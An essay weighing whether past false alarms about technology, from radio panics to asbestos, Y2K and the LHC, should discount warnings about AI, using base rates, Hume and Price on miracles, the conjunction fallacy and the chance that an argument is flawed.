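Some defenders of the argument care less about how old fears turned out than about how alike they sound. A reader who replied to Alexander in the comments on Astral Codex Ten cited a quotation attributed to Plato about the bad behaviour of the young. If people can't tell whether a complaint comes from ancient Athens or from last week, older people may make it whatever the young are like, in which case it is no evidence about today's children. The quotation is fake, as other readers pointed out, but the reasoning is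 good, and a complaint of that kind would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) gives the fullest evidence for such a pattern. It begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and who compared them to alcoholics. The number of radios Americans owned had grown from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million by 1940. Researchers have since asked almost the same questions about comic books, television, video games and social media. In 1935, the head of a child study association had already observed that these worries repeat, listing the cinema, the car, the telephone and cheap paperbacks as earlier things that had frightened parents.

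Orben describes a cycle in which adults grow worried about a technology that children have taken up, and politicians adopt the cause and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory to build on, so they start again with the questions their predecessors asked about the last technology. Before they can answer, a newer technology arrives and attention moves to it.

*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) found that people are less inclined to think a technology corrupts the young if they have personal experience of it. A fear that depends on a person's age isn't a good guide to the technology, though it could still be correct.

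So the first premise is true of new media and children, but less clearly true of the fear that technology will destroy civilisation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which is sympathetic to the argument from past fears, finds no popular fear of that sort in the Industrial Revolution, nor when railways and electric light reached city dwellers from the 1860s. Some Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end with it, but the public took little notice. Earlier apocalyptic Christian movements expected Christ to end the world, and looked forward to a permanent utopia. On this account, the fear became popular only after the First World War, as people extrapolated from the new weapons, and its focus has since shifted to nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and AI. The record therefore covers about a century and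 perhaps half a dozen fears, some of them still unresolved.

### Whether the fears proved false

Orben's history supports the second premise less than people who cite it tend to assume. She says that evidence did not calm the public in any of her cases. People lost interest when the next technology came along. In the television debate, a US government task force concluded that violent programmes were a major contributor to violence in society, even though important earlier research had found that television did not make children more aggressive. People stopped arguing about radio without settling whether Preston was right. Orben herself thinks people will eventually invent seriously harmful technologies.

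Testing the premise requires checking each warning in a set. The closest attempt for technology in general is *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). Most of the report's case studies are false negatives, meaning dangers that authorities failed to act on despite warnings. While preparing the first volume, published in 2001, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of the opposite mistake, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner later searched for such examples themselves.

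They searched publications for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This produced 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from four publications. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) had already described these cases. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", which they put at 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. They judged the evidence first by reviews from international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then by those from national agencies, and used individual studies only if there were no such reviews.

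| How they classified the case | Number of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | About a third | Acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | About a third | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that regulators never acted on | Part of the remainder | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Claim of safety that covered only some of the risks | Part of the remainder | Nuclear power |
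| Trade-off between two risks | Part of the remainder | Nitrites in bacon, which may help cause cancer but prevent botulism |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | The US swine flu programme of 1976 |

The other three false positives were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, US regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a blight returned.

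The swine flu false alarm shows how an outside view based on a handful of cases can mislead. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the deadly flu of 1918, and one of them died. Officials noted that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and that epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 pointed to another around 1977. President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The vaccinations caused some deaths.

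Four in 88, or under 5 per cent, is not an estimate of how often warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner started from alleged false alarms, so their list leaves out true warnings that nobody disputes. Their definition also excludes many warnings that would ordinarily be called false alarms. They agree that large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and exclude the case only because no regulator restricted the vaccine. They exclude a supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer for the same reason. Some of the uncertain cases may well have been false alarms too, and the evidence on mobile phones has become more reassuring since they wrote.

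The two men were not neutral on the subject either. They conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, although they never counted false negatives by a similar method. *More or less precaution?*, another chapter of the same European Environment Agency report, blames much of the opposition to precautionary rules on vested interests. The two men's work does show that published lists of false alarms are unreliable, since about a third of the listed cases turned out to be real risks. This is a problem for anyone who supports the second premise with such a list.

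Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closer to estimating a base rate in a 2004 book, one of Hansen and Tickner's four main sources. He examined 31 US health controversies from 1948 to 1971, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a notice from the book's publisher, Resources for the Future. They came from a list that another researcher had compiled in the 1970s by selecting public controversies, which is a better method than collecting alleged mistakes. With 30 to 50 years of hindsight, Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

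On these figures, 58 per cent of the warnings were true. The sample is small and covers one country, and a valid warning about a food additive is very different from a valid warning about a catastrophe. Still, the second premise seems to be false for health controversies of that period.

Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished the true warnings early on. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from government agents or campaigners, and isolated warnings were true more often than those raised amid other scares. The amount of press hype made no difference. One exception to both patterns is Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which warned about the pesticide DDT. Carson was a writer without a research post, and her book came out soon after other health scares.

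### Warnings that people ignored

Asbestos and leaded petrol are both among the European report's cases, but a column about unfounded panics is unlikely to mention either. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers and that its particles looked jagged under a microscope. Britain did not regulate the dust in factories until 1931 or ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Asbestos-related cancers take decades to develop, so thousands of people in Britain still die each year from past exposure.

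In the 1920s American companies began adding lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly. In October 1924 workers at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive began to hallucinate, and five of them died. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General then examined garage workers and drivers, and reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban, though it wanted further research. Companies then sold leaded petrol around the world. Much later Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the European report's chapter on lead, showed that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse on intelligence tests. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

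For most of the twentieth century, a historian could reasonably have listed Henderson's warning among the false alarms. Official experts had investigated it, motorists had used the fuel for decades, and no obvious disaster had followed. Any record compiled today may contain similar mistakes, especially about harms that develop slowly.

### How the record gets distorted

Ridiculous fears make better stories than sensible ones. Victorians who thought cycling would give women "bicycle face" are more fun to read about than a factory inspector who was right about dust. Catchy names also make fears easier to remember. Kitson traces "Frankenfood" to a pun in a letter that an English professor sent to the *New York Times* in 1992, and "grey goo" to a two-paragraph thought experiment whose author later wished he had never coined the term. People who rely on memory will therefore find plenty of silly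 fears. It's harder to say how much this biases their estimate of the ratio of unfounded to justified fears, since they will also have forgotten many dull warnings that came to nothing, and famous disasters such as thalidomide are memorable too.

Other fears came true, but people no longer count them because they have accepted the result. This is the main point of *The Doomers Were Right*. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people value memorising less. Even the fear of coffee was partly justified. Monarchs worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander, too, notes that people who met in them helped to organise the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. algon33 concedes that the warners got many details wrong, exaggerated the damage and missed large benefits, and thinks the changes were worth it overall, though people in the past, with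 different values, might not have agreed.

This essay scores predictions generously. Few would fail if "coffee houses will destroy society" counts as true because some revolutionaries drank coffee. But the essay shows that deciding whether a fear came true requires judging at least whether the predicted change happened and whether it was bad. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026), which suggests that some current worries about AI may be misplaced, cites "privacy panic cycles" in which people objected to portable cameras, and later to drones, and then got used to them. People may have adjusted because the devices were harmless, or because they came to expect less privacy.

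*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces similar fears about jobs back to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, and treats these fears as a standing example of misplaced alarm. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School, in Fortune (2026), adds recent failed predictions, including one that truck drivers would be obsolete as early as 2019. Both make a strong case against the prediction that machines will cause lasting mass unemployment. But the Luddites mostly feared for their own trade and wages, and many of them were right. They can therefore count as a false alarm or a true one, depending on which prediction is being tested.

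Precautions can also make a true warning look false. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and in the 1990s engineers warned that these programs would treat 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went badly wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people now remember the "Y2K" problem as a false alarm.

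Commenters on Astral Codex Ten disagreed about how much the Y2K repairs had mattered. One complained that when experts prevent a disaster, people remember the experts as having been wrong. Another had expected serious damage among small businesses, about half of which, by his estimate, had done nothing to prepare. Little happened to them either, and he still wasn't sure why. Someone else suggested that they mostly used standard software that the makers had already fixed. The fault was real. At a hospital in Sheffield, a computer that had not been properly fixed miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of Down's syndrome. But we can't test how much more damage there would have been if less had been spent on repairs.

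There was also more than one warning about Y2K. Engineers correctly warned that unrepaired programs would fail. Others were still arguing late in 1999 that the repairs could not be finished in time and that catastrophe would follow, and they were wrong. Counting Y2K as a single case means leaving out one of these warnings.

Precautions can greatly reduce the share of warnings that are followed by disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 warnings describe dangers that would do great harm if ignored, and that people act in time to prevent 20 of them. A historian who counts disasters will find 10, a base rate of 10 per cent. That is the right figure for predicting what will happen if people respond to the next warning as they usually do. The right figure for deciding whether to respond is 30 per cent, so a sceptic who uses the lower figure to argue against precautions underestimates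 the risk of going without them.

No record of past technology fears can include human extinction, because nobody would survive to write it. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each of which develops ten dangerous technologies in turn. If each technology has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone on the planet, about 349 planets will survive all ten. If the chance is 1 per cent, about 904 will. Either way, historians on every surviving planet will look back on ten warnings of extinction, none of which came true.

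If ten survivals are treated like any other run of results, they favour the lower risk by 904 to 349, or about 2.6 to 1. But they arguably favour neither risk if nobody could have observed any other outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether people may count their own survival as evidence in this way. The problem arises only for extinction and events close to it. A technological accident that killed half of humanity would leave many people to record it, so the absence of any such accident is evidence that they are uncommon. Nor does the problem affect the record on coffee or radio, whose critics never predicted extinction.

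### Whether the present fear is of the same kind

Past predictions that civilisation was about to end are a much closer comparison than coffee for the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. The political scientist John Mueller (2026) collects a century of them in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. A British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. According to Mueller, later alarmists turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and were then "left with AI".

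These fears at least match the present one in scale, and Morgenthau's confidence looks badly misplaced. But they are weaker evidence about how AI works. Several share a single mechanism, war between great powers, so they are closer to one repeated case than to many independent ones. One was also partly right, since the next war came and killed tens of millions of people. Mueller himself thinks the *New York Times* was essentially correct that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If that is why the nuclear predictions failed, their failure is reassuring about AI mainly if people decide to restrain it.

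Mueller complains that today's alarmists have protected themselves by giving AI only a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, because if everyone survives, they can claim to have been 90 per cent right. He is correct that one decade would hardly test them. If nothing happens, the odds favouring their forecast over a forecast of almost no risk fall by only a tenth. For the same reason, past survival is weak evidence against anyone who gave a modest probability. Even if twenty independent warnings were each right to give a 10 per cent chance of disaster, there would be about a 12 per cent chance that no disaster happened. A record of failed prophecies is strong evidence against people like Morgenthau, who said that disaster was certain, but much weaker evidence against people who said that it was possible.

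The people giving the warning may differ as well. Kitson predicts that someone will be mocking the great AI panic in 30 years, but admits that the loudest alarms now come from the people who build AI, which he calls "a genuinely new development". A reader on Astral Codex Ten made a similar point about the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and thought their nearest predecessors were the Manhattan Project scientists who worried about nuclear weapons. Mazur's finding about scientific sources gives this some support. By contrast, another reader proposed as a rule that most threats come to nothing when the people who describe them stand to gain from being believed. Some of the people who build AI might both warn about their own technology and stand to gain from being believed, and neither reader had counted any cases.

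Palladium grants that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction of doom separately from the general pattern. The pattern is also more useful for some fears about AI than for others. A parent who worries that chatbots will ruin a child's attention is repeating a complaint that parents made about radio, and it's fair to ask for good evidence before acting on it. The fear that machines will take control is old too. Alan Turing told BBC listeners around 1950 to expect it, and it hasn't happened. But the computers of 1950 could not have taken control of anything, so the fact that they didn't is a poor test of his warning.

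## How much a detailed argument should count

Many current warnings, like Turing's, can't yet be tested, so a listener often has little to go on except the argument itself. How much the argument should change the listener's mind depends on how often people make equally good arguments for dangers that don't exist. Eighteenth-century philosophers worked on a closely related problem when they argued about miracles.

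### Hume, Price and the lottery

In his 1748 essay "Of Miracles", the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked whether to believe someone who claims, for example, to have seen a dead man come back to life. In everyone's experience the dead stay dead, while witnesses sometimes lie or make mistakes. Hume's rule was to accept such a report only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event, and he thought no report had ever met that standard. A sceptic about technology fears reasons similarly that a catastrophe is unlikely, because a long run of technologies has caused none, while false alarms are common.

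Hume's rule is sometimes right. Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, gives the example of a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test is correct 99.9 per cent of the time, whether or not the person has the condition. If a billion people took it, 999 of the thousand who have the condition would test positive, but so would 999,999 people who don't. Someone with a positive result would have only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition. A wrong result is much less surprising than the condition, so Hume would rightly disbelieve a positive result.

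Richard Price, a moral philosopher and expert on insurance mathematics, thought the rule failed in general. He had edited the essay on probability that his friend Thomas Bayes left behind, and Stigler (2018) argues in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* that he did so to refute Hume. One of the examples Price added to the essay is a die that shows the same face a million times. He used the same numbers in his 1767 reply to Hume, this time for a million tides.

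In that reply, reprinted in Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure*, Price points out that we constantly believe reports of improbable things. He imagines a newspaper that is right two times in three and reports nine unusual facts, such as a birth of triplets or a death by lightning. Each fact is rarer than a newspaper error, but anyone who rejected all nine for that reason would reject about six true reports. Lotteries are a more extreme example, because the odds against any particular draw are enormous, yet we believe even an ordinary report of the result.

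Millican puts the newspaper and the lottery together. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and a careless clerk at the local paper takes down the winning number correctly 99 per cent of the time. When he gets it wrong, he writes one of the other numbers at random. The paper says that ticket 718 has won. By Hume's rule the holder of that ticket should not believe it, because the paper is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the ticket had only a 0.1 per cent chance of winning. But there are two ways for the paper to print 718:

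- The ticket won and the clerk wrote it down correctly: 0.1% × 99% = 0.099%
- Another ticket won, the clerk made a mistake, and of the 999 wrong numbers he happened to write 718: 99.9% × 1% × 1/999 = 0.001%

A true report that 718 won is 99 times as probable as a false one, so the holder can be 99 per cent sure of having won. A win for 718 was improbable, but a false report of that particular number was much less probable. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.01/999, or about 99,000, which is more than enough to overcome a prior of 1 in 1,000.

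The result depends on how the clerk makes his mistakes. Suppose instead that a friend of his holds ticket 718, and whenever the clerk gets the number wrong, he writes 718 to please the friend. He is still right 99 per cent of the time. A false report of 718 now has a probability of 99.9% × 1%, or about 1 per cent, which is about ten times the probability of a true one. If the clerk reports 718, the chance that his friend has won is therefore only about 9 per cent.

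Price did not always see this. He claimed that if an honest witness misjudges colours one time in ten, the odds are nine to one that the witness's report of a black ball is true, whether black balls are common or rare in the heap. Earman shows this is wrong. With 99 white balls and one black, 1,000 draws will produce about 10 black balls, of which the witness correctly reports 9. They will also produce about 990 white balls, and the witness will report 99 of them as black, because black is the only other possible answer. So only 9 of the 108 reports of a black ball, or 1 in 12, are true.

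### Why a warning is not a lottery report

Price recognised that some subjects attract false reports. We would believe someone who said that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery, but hesitate if they said it was number 1, although the two are equally likely. If people had bet on a particular number, we would doubt a reporter who knew about the bet but trust a stranger who didn't. Price thought this was because surprising stories attract attention, which tempts people to deceive.

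Warnings of disaster have this problem too. People who are wrong about a new technology are more likely to predict catastrophe than to make any particular dull error, because catastrophe is interesting and some people gain money or influence by predicting it. A false warning of catastrophe is much more probable than a false report of ticket 718 from an unbiased clerk, so the warning has a correspondingly lower likelihood ratio. Other people gain by predicting safety, so reassurance from a company that sells the technology deserves similar suspicion.

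Another difference is that readers can check a newspaper's lottery reports and learn how reliable it is, but few people have a comparable record of warnings about unprecedented technologies. A warning is also usually a prediction, whereas Price was defending testimony, which he called "SENSE at second-hand". Lucy Deane's report of jagged asbestos dust was testimony in that sense, but Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop that nobody has observed running at full speed, so honesty and careful observation aren't enough to make someone right about it.

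Millican corrects Hume's rule so that it covers both the lottery and the genetic test. Before believing a report of an improbable event, one should ask how probable that same report would be if the event had not happened. Unless that probability is lower than the prior probability of the event, the report can't make the event more likely than not. Suppose the prior for a disaster is 1 per cent. If there was a 30 per cent chance that somebody would make an equally persuasive case for it even if the technology were safe, the case alone can't raise the probability to one half.

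Price was also right that a record can mislead when conditions change. He discusses a king of Siam who refused to believe that water in Europe froze in winter. The king's experience of water was long and uniform, but he had never seen what cold does to it. Price says that anyone arguing from experience should first check that the new case doesn't differ from the old ones in a relevant way. A warning about a new technology may identify such a difference, or it may be another false alarm.

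How often someone has raised the alarm also matters. The philosopher Robert Fogelin imagined Henry, who keeps telling people about his meetings with celebrities, and argued that the improbability of the stories alone makes him unbelievable. In *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, McGrew argues that the crucial fact is that Henry tells several stories about independent events. By the same reasoning, someone who has predicted five unrelated catastrophes should lose credibility faster than someone who has described one danger five times.

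### Detail and long chains

Adding detail to a story makes it less probable, because there are more ways for it to be wrong. If B is any extra detail, P(A and B) can never be higher than P(A). People often judge the more detailed story to be more probable, an error that Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky named the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* describes an experiment in which 68 per cent of people thought it more likely that President Reagan would both support unwed mothers and cut funding for local governments than that he would support unwed mothers.

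In their 1983 paper on the fallacy, Tversky and Kahneman reported that professional forecasters made it too. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher figures, even though relations could have been suspended for many other reasons. An outcome is easier to imagine once people have a cause in mind.

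A vivid account of how AI takes over the world could mislead people in this way. If it names the company, the year and the weapon, readers may find it more believable than a plain statement that people could lose control of AI, even though it must be less probable. But this is a reason to doubt the particular story, not the general claim. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives an example in which the vice president becomes president because the president is removed from office. Even if the president isn't removed, the vice president might still become president by winning an election.

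Arguments with many steps have a related weakness. If a conclusion requires six independent things to happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance, the probability of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. A listener who finds each step convincing may accept the conclusion without noticing how much the small doubts add up. The blog post *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the claim that people commonly fail to multiply the probabilities of a chain of independent events.

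But multiplying probabilities can also mislead. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, such as heightened scrutiny and the first two state contests. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures for the remaining two implied a 25 per cent chance of nomination, while prediction markets implied 75 per cent.

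*multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, uses this case to illustrate a mistake that Yudkowsky thinks is common. It grants that a low figure in advance might have been reasonable. The problem was what Silver would have had to believe in March. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so he should have a better chance at the fifth. The correct formula uses conditional probabilities:

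P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

In the six-step example, suppose the first step still has an 80 per cent chance, but each success makes the next more likely, so that the later steps have chances of 85, 90, 92, 95 and 95 per cent. The chance of all six happening is then about 51 per cent, nearly twice the 26 per cent for independent steps. If the steps either all happen or all fail, it is 80 per cent. We therefore can't work out the overall chance if we know only that each step, considered separately, has an 80 per cent chance.

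People also tend to avoid probabilities as high as 95 per cent because they have learned that overconfidence is common. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who does this can make almost any event look improbable, even one that later happens, by dividing it into enough stages. For the markets to be right about Trump in March, the last two stages had to be roughly 80 and 90 per cent likely.

Some stages may not be necessary. Chan and colleagues' loop could stall because experiments run short of computing power, but people might still lose control of AI systems that improved more slowly. If three independent routes each have a 26 per cent chance of leading to the same disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 60 per cent.

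An alarmist can raise the estimated chance of disaster by adding alternative routes to it just as easily as a sceptic can lower it by adding stages. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns about adding routes. A 10 per cent chance may sound like a modest guess for a route that nobody has studied, but ten independent routes with that chance each give a 65 per cent chance of disaster. If the true chance of each is only 1 per cent, the total is less than 10 per cent.

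Yudkowsky's recommendation to abandon the multiplying method seems too strong, because the formula above is a theorem and writing down the steps shows where people disagree. A better approach is to state each probability assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, ask which steps have alternatives, and compare the product with an estimate made some other way. Reassuring arguments need the same treatment, since the claim that people will correct a technology after its first failure also depends on a chain of conditions.

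### Readers who can be persuaded of anything

So far the listener has been able to tell a strong step in the argument from a weak one. Scott Alexander doubts that most people can do this on unfamiliar subjects. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around near-collisions between planets. Alexander found the books convincing, then the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals. Other eccentric historians also persuaded him, though their theories contradicted each other, so he must have found several false arguments convincing. He decided that finding an argument about ancient history convincing told him nothing about whether it was true, and that he should accept what professional historians believed.

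His conclusion follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a reader finds 90 per cent of arguments for true claims convincing, and 85 per cent of arguments for false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, so a convincing argument should raise this reader's confidence in a claim from 1 per cent to just under 1.1 per cent. It is then rational for the reader to reply, "I can't see what's wrong with it, but I still don't believe it." In a letter that Earman quotes, Hume similarly said he had never known anyone to examine nonsense at length without ending up believing it.

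This applies to arguments for calm as much as arguments for alarm. A reader who can't judge Chan and colleagues' estimates of r can't judge an essay disputing them either, and should give both about the same small weight. The reader's confusion doesn't count against the argument, because the reader would be confused whether or not it was sound. Somebody else may be a much better judge, and the same reader may judge better on another subject. A plumber who is easily misled about ancient Egypt may be very hard to mislead about boilers.

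### Arguments that people went looking for

A reader who is good at judging arguments can still be misled by which ones they come across. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this objection in a 2023 post on why he doubted that AI is likely to wipe out humanity. He suspected that people had put far more effort into finding and spreading arguments for the danger than against it. If so, the case for alarm may seem stronger to someone who reads everything available and judges it fairly, but only because more effort went into making it.

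An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that each attempt to write a persuasive argument succeeds 20 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 5 per cent of the time if it isn't. A persuasive argument from a single attempt then has a likelihood ratio of 4. But if 50 people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is almost 100 per cent if the danger is real and still 92 per cent if it isn't, so learning only that somebody has written a persuasive argument has a likelihood ratio of less than 1.1. Knowing how many attempts succeeded would be far more useful, since we would expect about 10 successes if the danger is real and 2 or 3 if it isn't.

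Persuasive arguments also spread more widely than dull replies. Earman mentions Charles Berlitz's *The Bermuda Triangle*, which sold several million copies. Larry Kusche went through the supposed disappearances one by one and found ordinary explanations. One ship, for example, had sunk in a storm while another crew watched. His book was never a bestseller. Someone who learned about the subject from the books their friends were reading would probably have heard only Berlitz's side.

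A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied to Sempere that some selection affects every widespread claim. He thought that when people have argued about a question for decades, with plenty of advocates on both sides, a reader can usually find the main counterarguments with a few more minutes of searching. On this view, selection justifies searching harder, but not staying uncertain no matter how strong the arguments look.

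That answers the part of Sempere's objection about spreading arguments, but not the part about finding them, since nobody can look up a counter-argument that no one has worked out. Sempere's suspicion is also less plausible now than when he wrote, because Andreessen's essay and Narayanan and Kapoor's have since appeared, and investors with billions of dollars in AI companies have an obvious reason to pay for good replies. A separate problem is that the people who choose to study the danger may also be a selected group.

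### When the argument may be wrong

Even careful experts overlook mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this implies for very small probabilities. They ask what to believe after reading a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. A reader who wants the overall chance has to allow for the argument being unsound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound":

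P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose the report looks excellent, and the reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand. The reader also thinks that, even if there were a flaw, the chance of catastrophe would be only one in a thousand. The chance that the report is flawed and catastrophe happens is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Adding the report's own estimate of one in a billion makes almost no difference. The reader should therefore put the risk about a thousand times higher than the report does, even without finding an error in it.

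One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of how often a scientific paper is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide flaws into mistakes in the theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculations. One of their examples of a faulty model is the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. Its designers understood the theory but neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

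Their main example is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Before it opened, some people feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. An earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), had raised a similar fear about "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert all the matter they touched. Physicists had a good general reply: cosmic rays have been causing collisions at even higher energies for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

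Turning this into a number was harder. One calculation put the risk from strangelets at RHIC below 2 in a billion per year, but it took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be about a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. After the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the cosmic-ray argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. They repaired the argument using what is known about when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

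Another group of physicists, led by Wit Busza, wrote that under one set of assumptions the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 5,000, and called this a comfortable margin. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), they changed the figure to 1 in 50,000 after the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems, and stopped giving an opinion on what risk was acceptable.

Ord and colleagues used the LHC to show how demanding the formula is. Suppose society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the chance of destroying it would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below about 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument, and concluded that CERN's safety report should not be treated as final.

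This is the most debatable step. A flaw in a safety argument usually doesn't make the world any less safe. The Busza group's paper needed correcting, but the correction didn't make strangelets any more likely to exist. If the LHC argument had failed, people would still have had whatever else they knew about black holes and accelerators, and many physicists would have put the remaining risk well below 0.15 per cent. Still, it would take extraordinary trust to believe the figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main study of LHC black holes, once mentioned in a talk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which reports the figure, argues that how low we can put the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is wrong.

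Additional arguments can reduce that chance. Giddings and Mangano's study had three. They argued that tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly to threaten the Earth, and current physics suggests they couldn't. If that was also wrong, any that grew fast enough to be dangerous would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Two arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed have only a 1 in a million chance of both being flawed, provided they don't share a mistake. The LHC has since run for years, but we can't tell from that whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

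The formula limits alarm in the same way. Suppose an argument, if sound, means a 95 per cent chance of disaster. A reader who gives it a 10 per cent chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 1 per cent, should put the risk at 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 10 per cent. If the same reader instead reads a proof of safety that, if sound, leaves a risk of one in a billion, and gives it a 95 per cent chance of being sound, the result is 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 2,000, which is half a million times the proof's own figure.

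In both calculations, the 1 per cent is the probability the reader would give the risk if the specific argument were unsound. The general record could supply this figure as a base rate, and the record matters less as the reader's trust in the argument increases.

Some readers objected that Ord and colleagues would have to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. The three replied that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems equally dangerous and the two risks cancel. But deciding whether a mechanism is plausible means looking at the specific argument. They also applied their method to their own argument, and concluded that even if it had a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, a risk that a report put at one in a billion should still rise to about one in ten million.

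### Putting the checks together

This illustration uses invented numbers. Of 10,000 warnings, 1 per cent are true. A careful reader studies the argument for each warning and is convinced by 90 per cent of the arguments for true warnings and 30 per cent of those for false ones. Hostile experts then try to refute the arguments that convinced the reader. An argument survives 80 per cent of the time if the warning is true and 10 per cent of the time if it is false.

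| Stage | True warnings left | False warnings left | Chance that a remaining warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reads the argument | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After it convinces a careful reader | 90 | 2,970 | 3% |
| After it survives hostile experts | 72 | 297 | 20% |

The first check has a likelihood ratio of 3 (0.9/0.3), and the second has a ratio of 8 (0.8/0.1). Someone who stops after reading a persuasive article should still think the warning is very probably false. If the argument also survives expert review, the warning is still probably false, but most people would take precautions against a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the experts refute the argument, the probability falls to about 0.7 per cent, below where it started.

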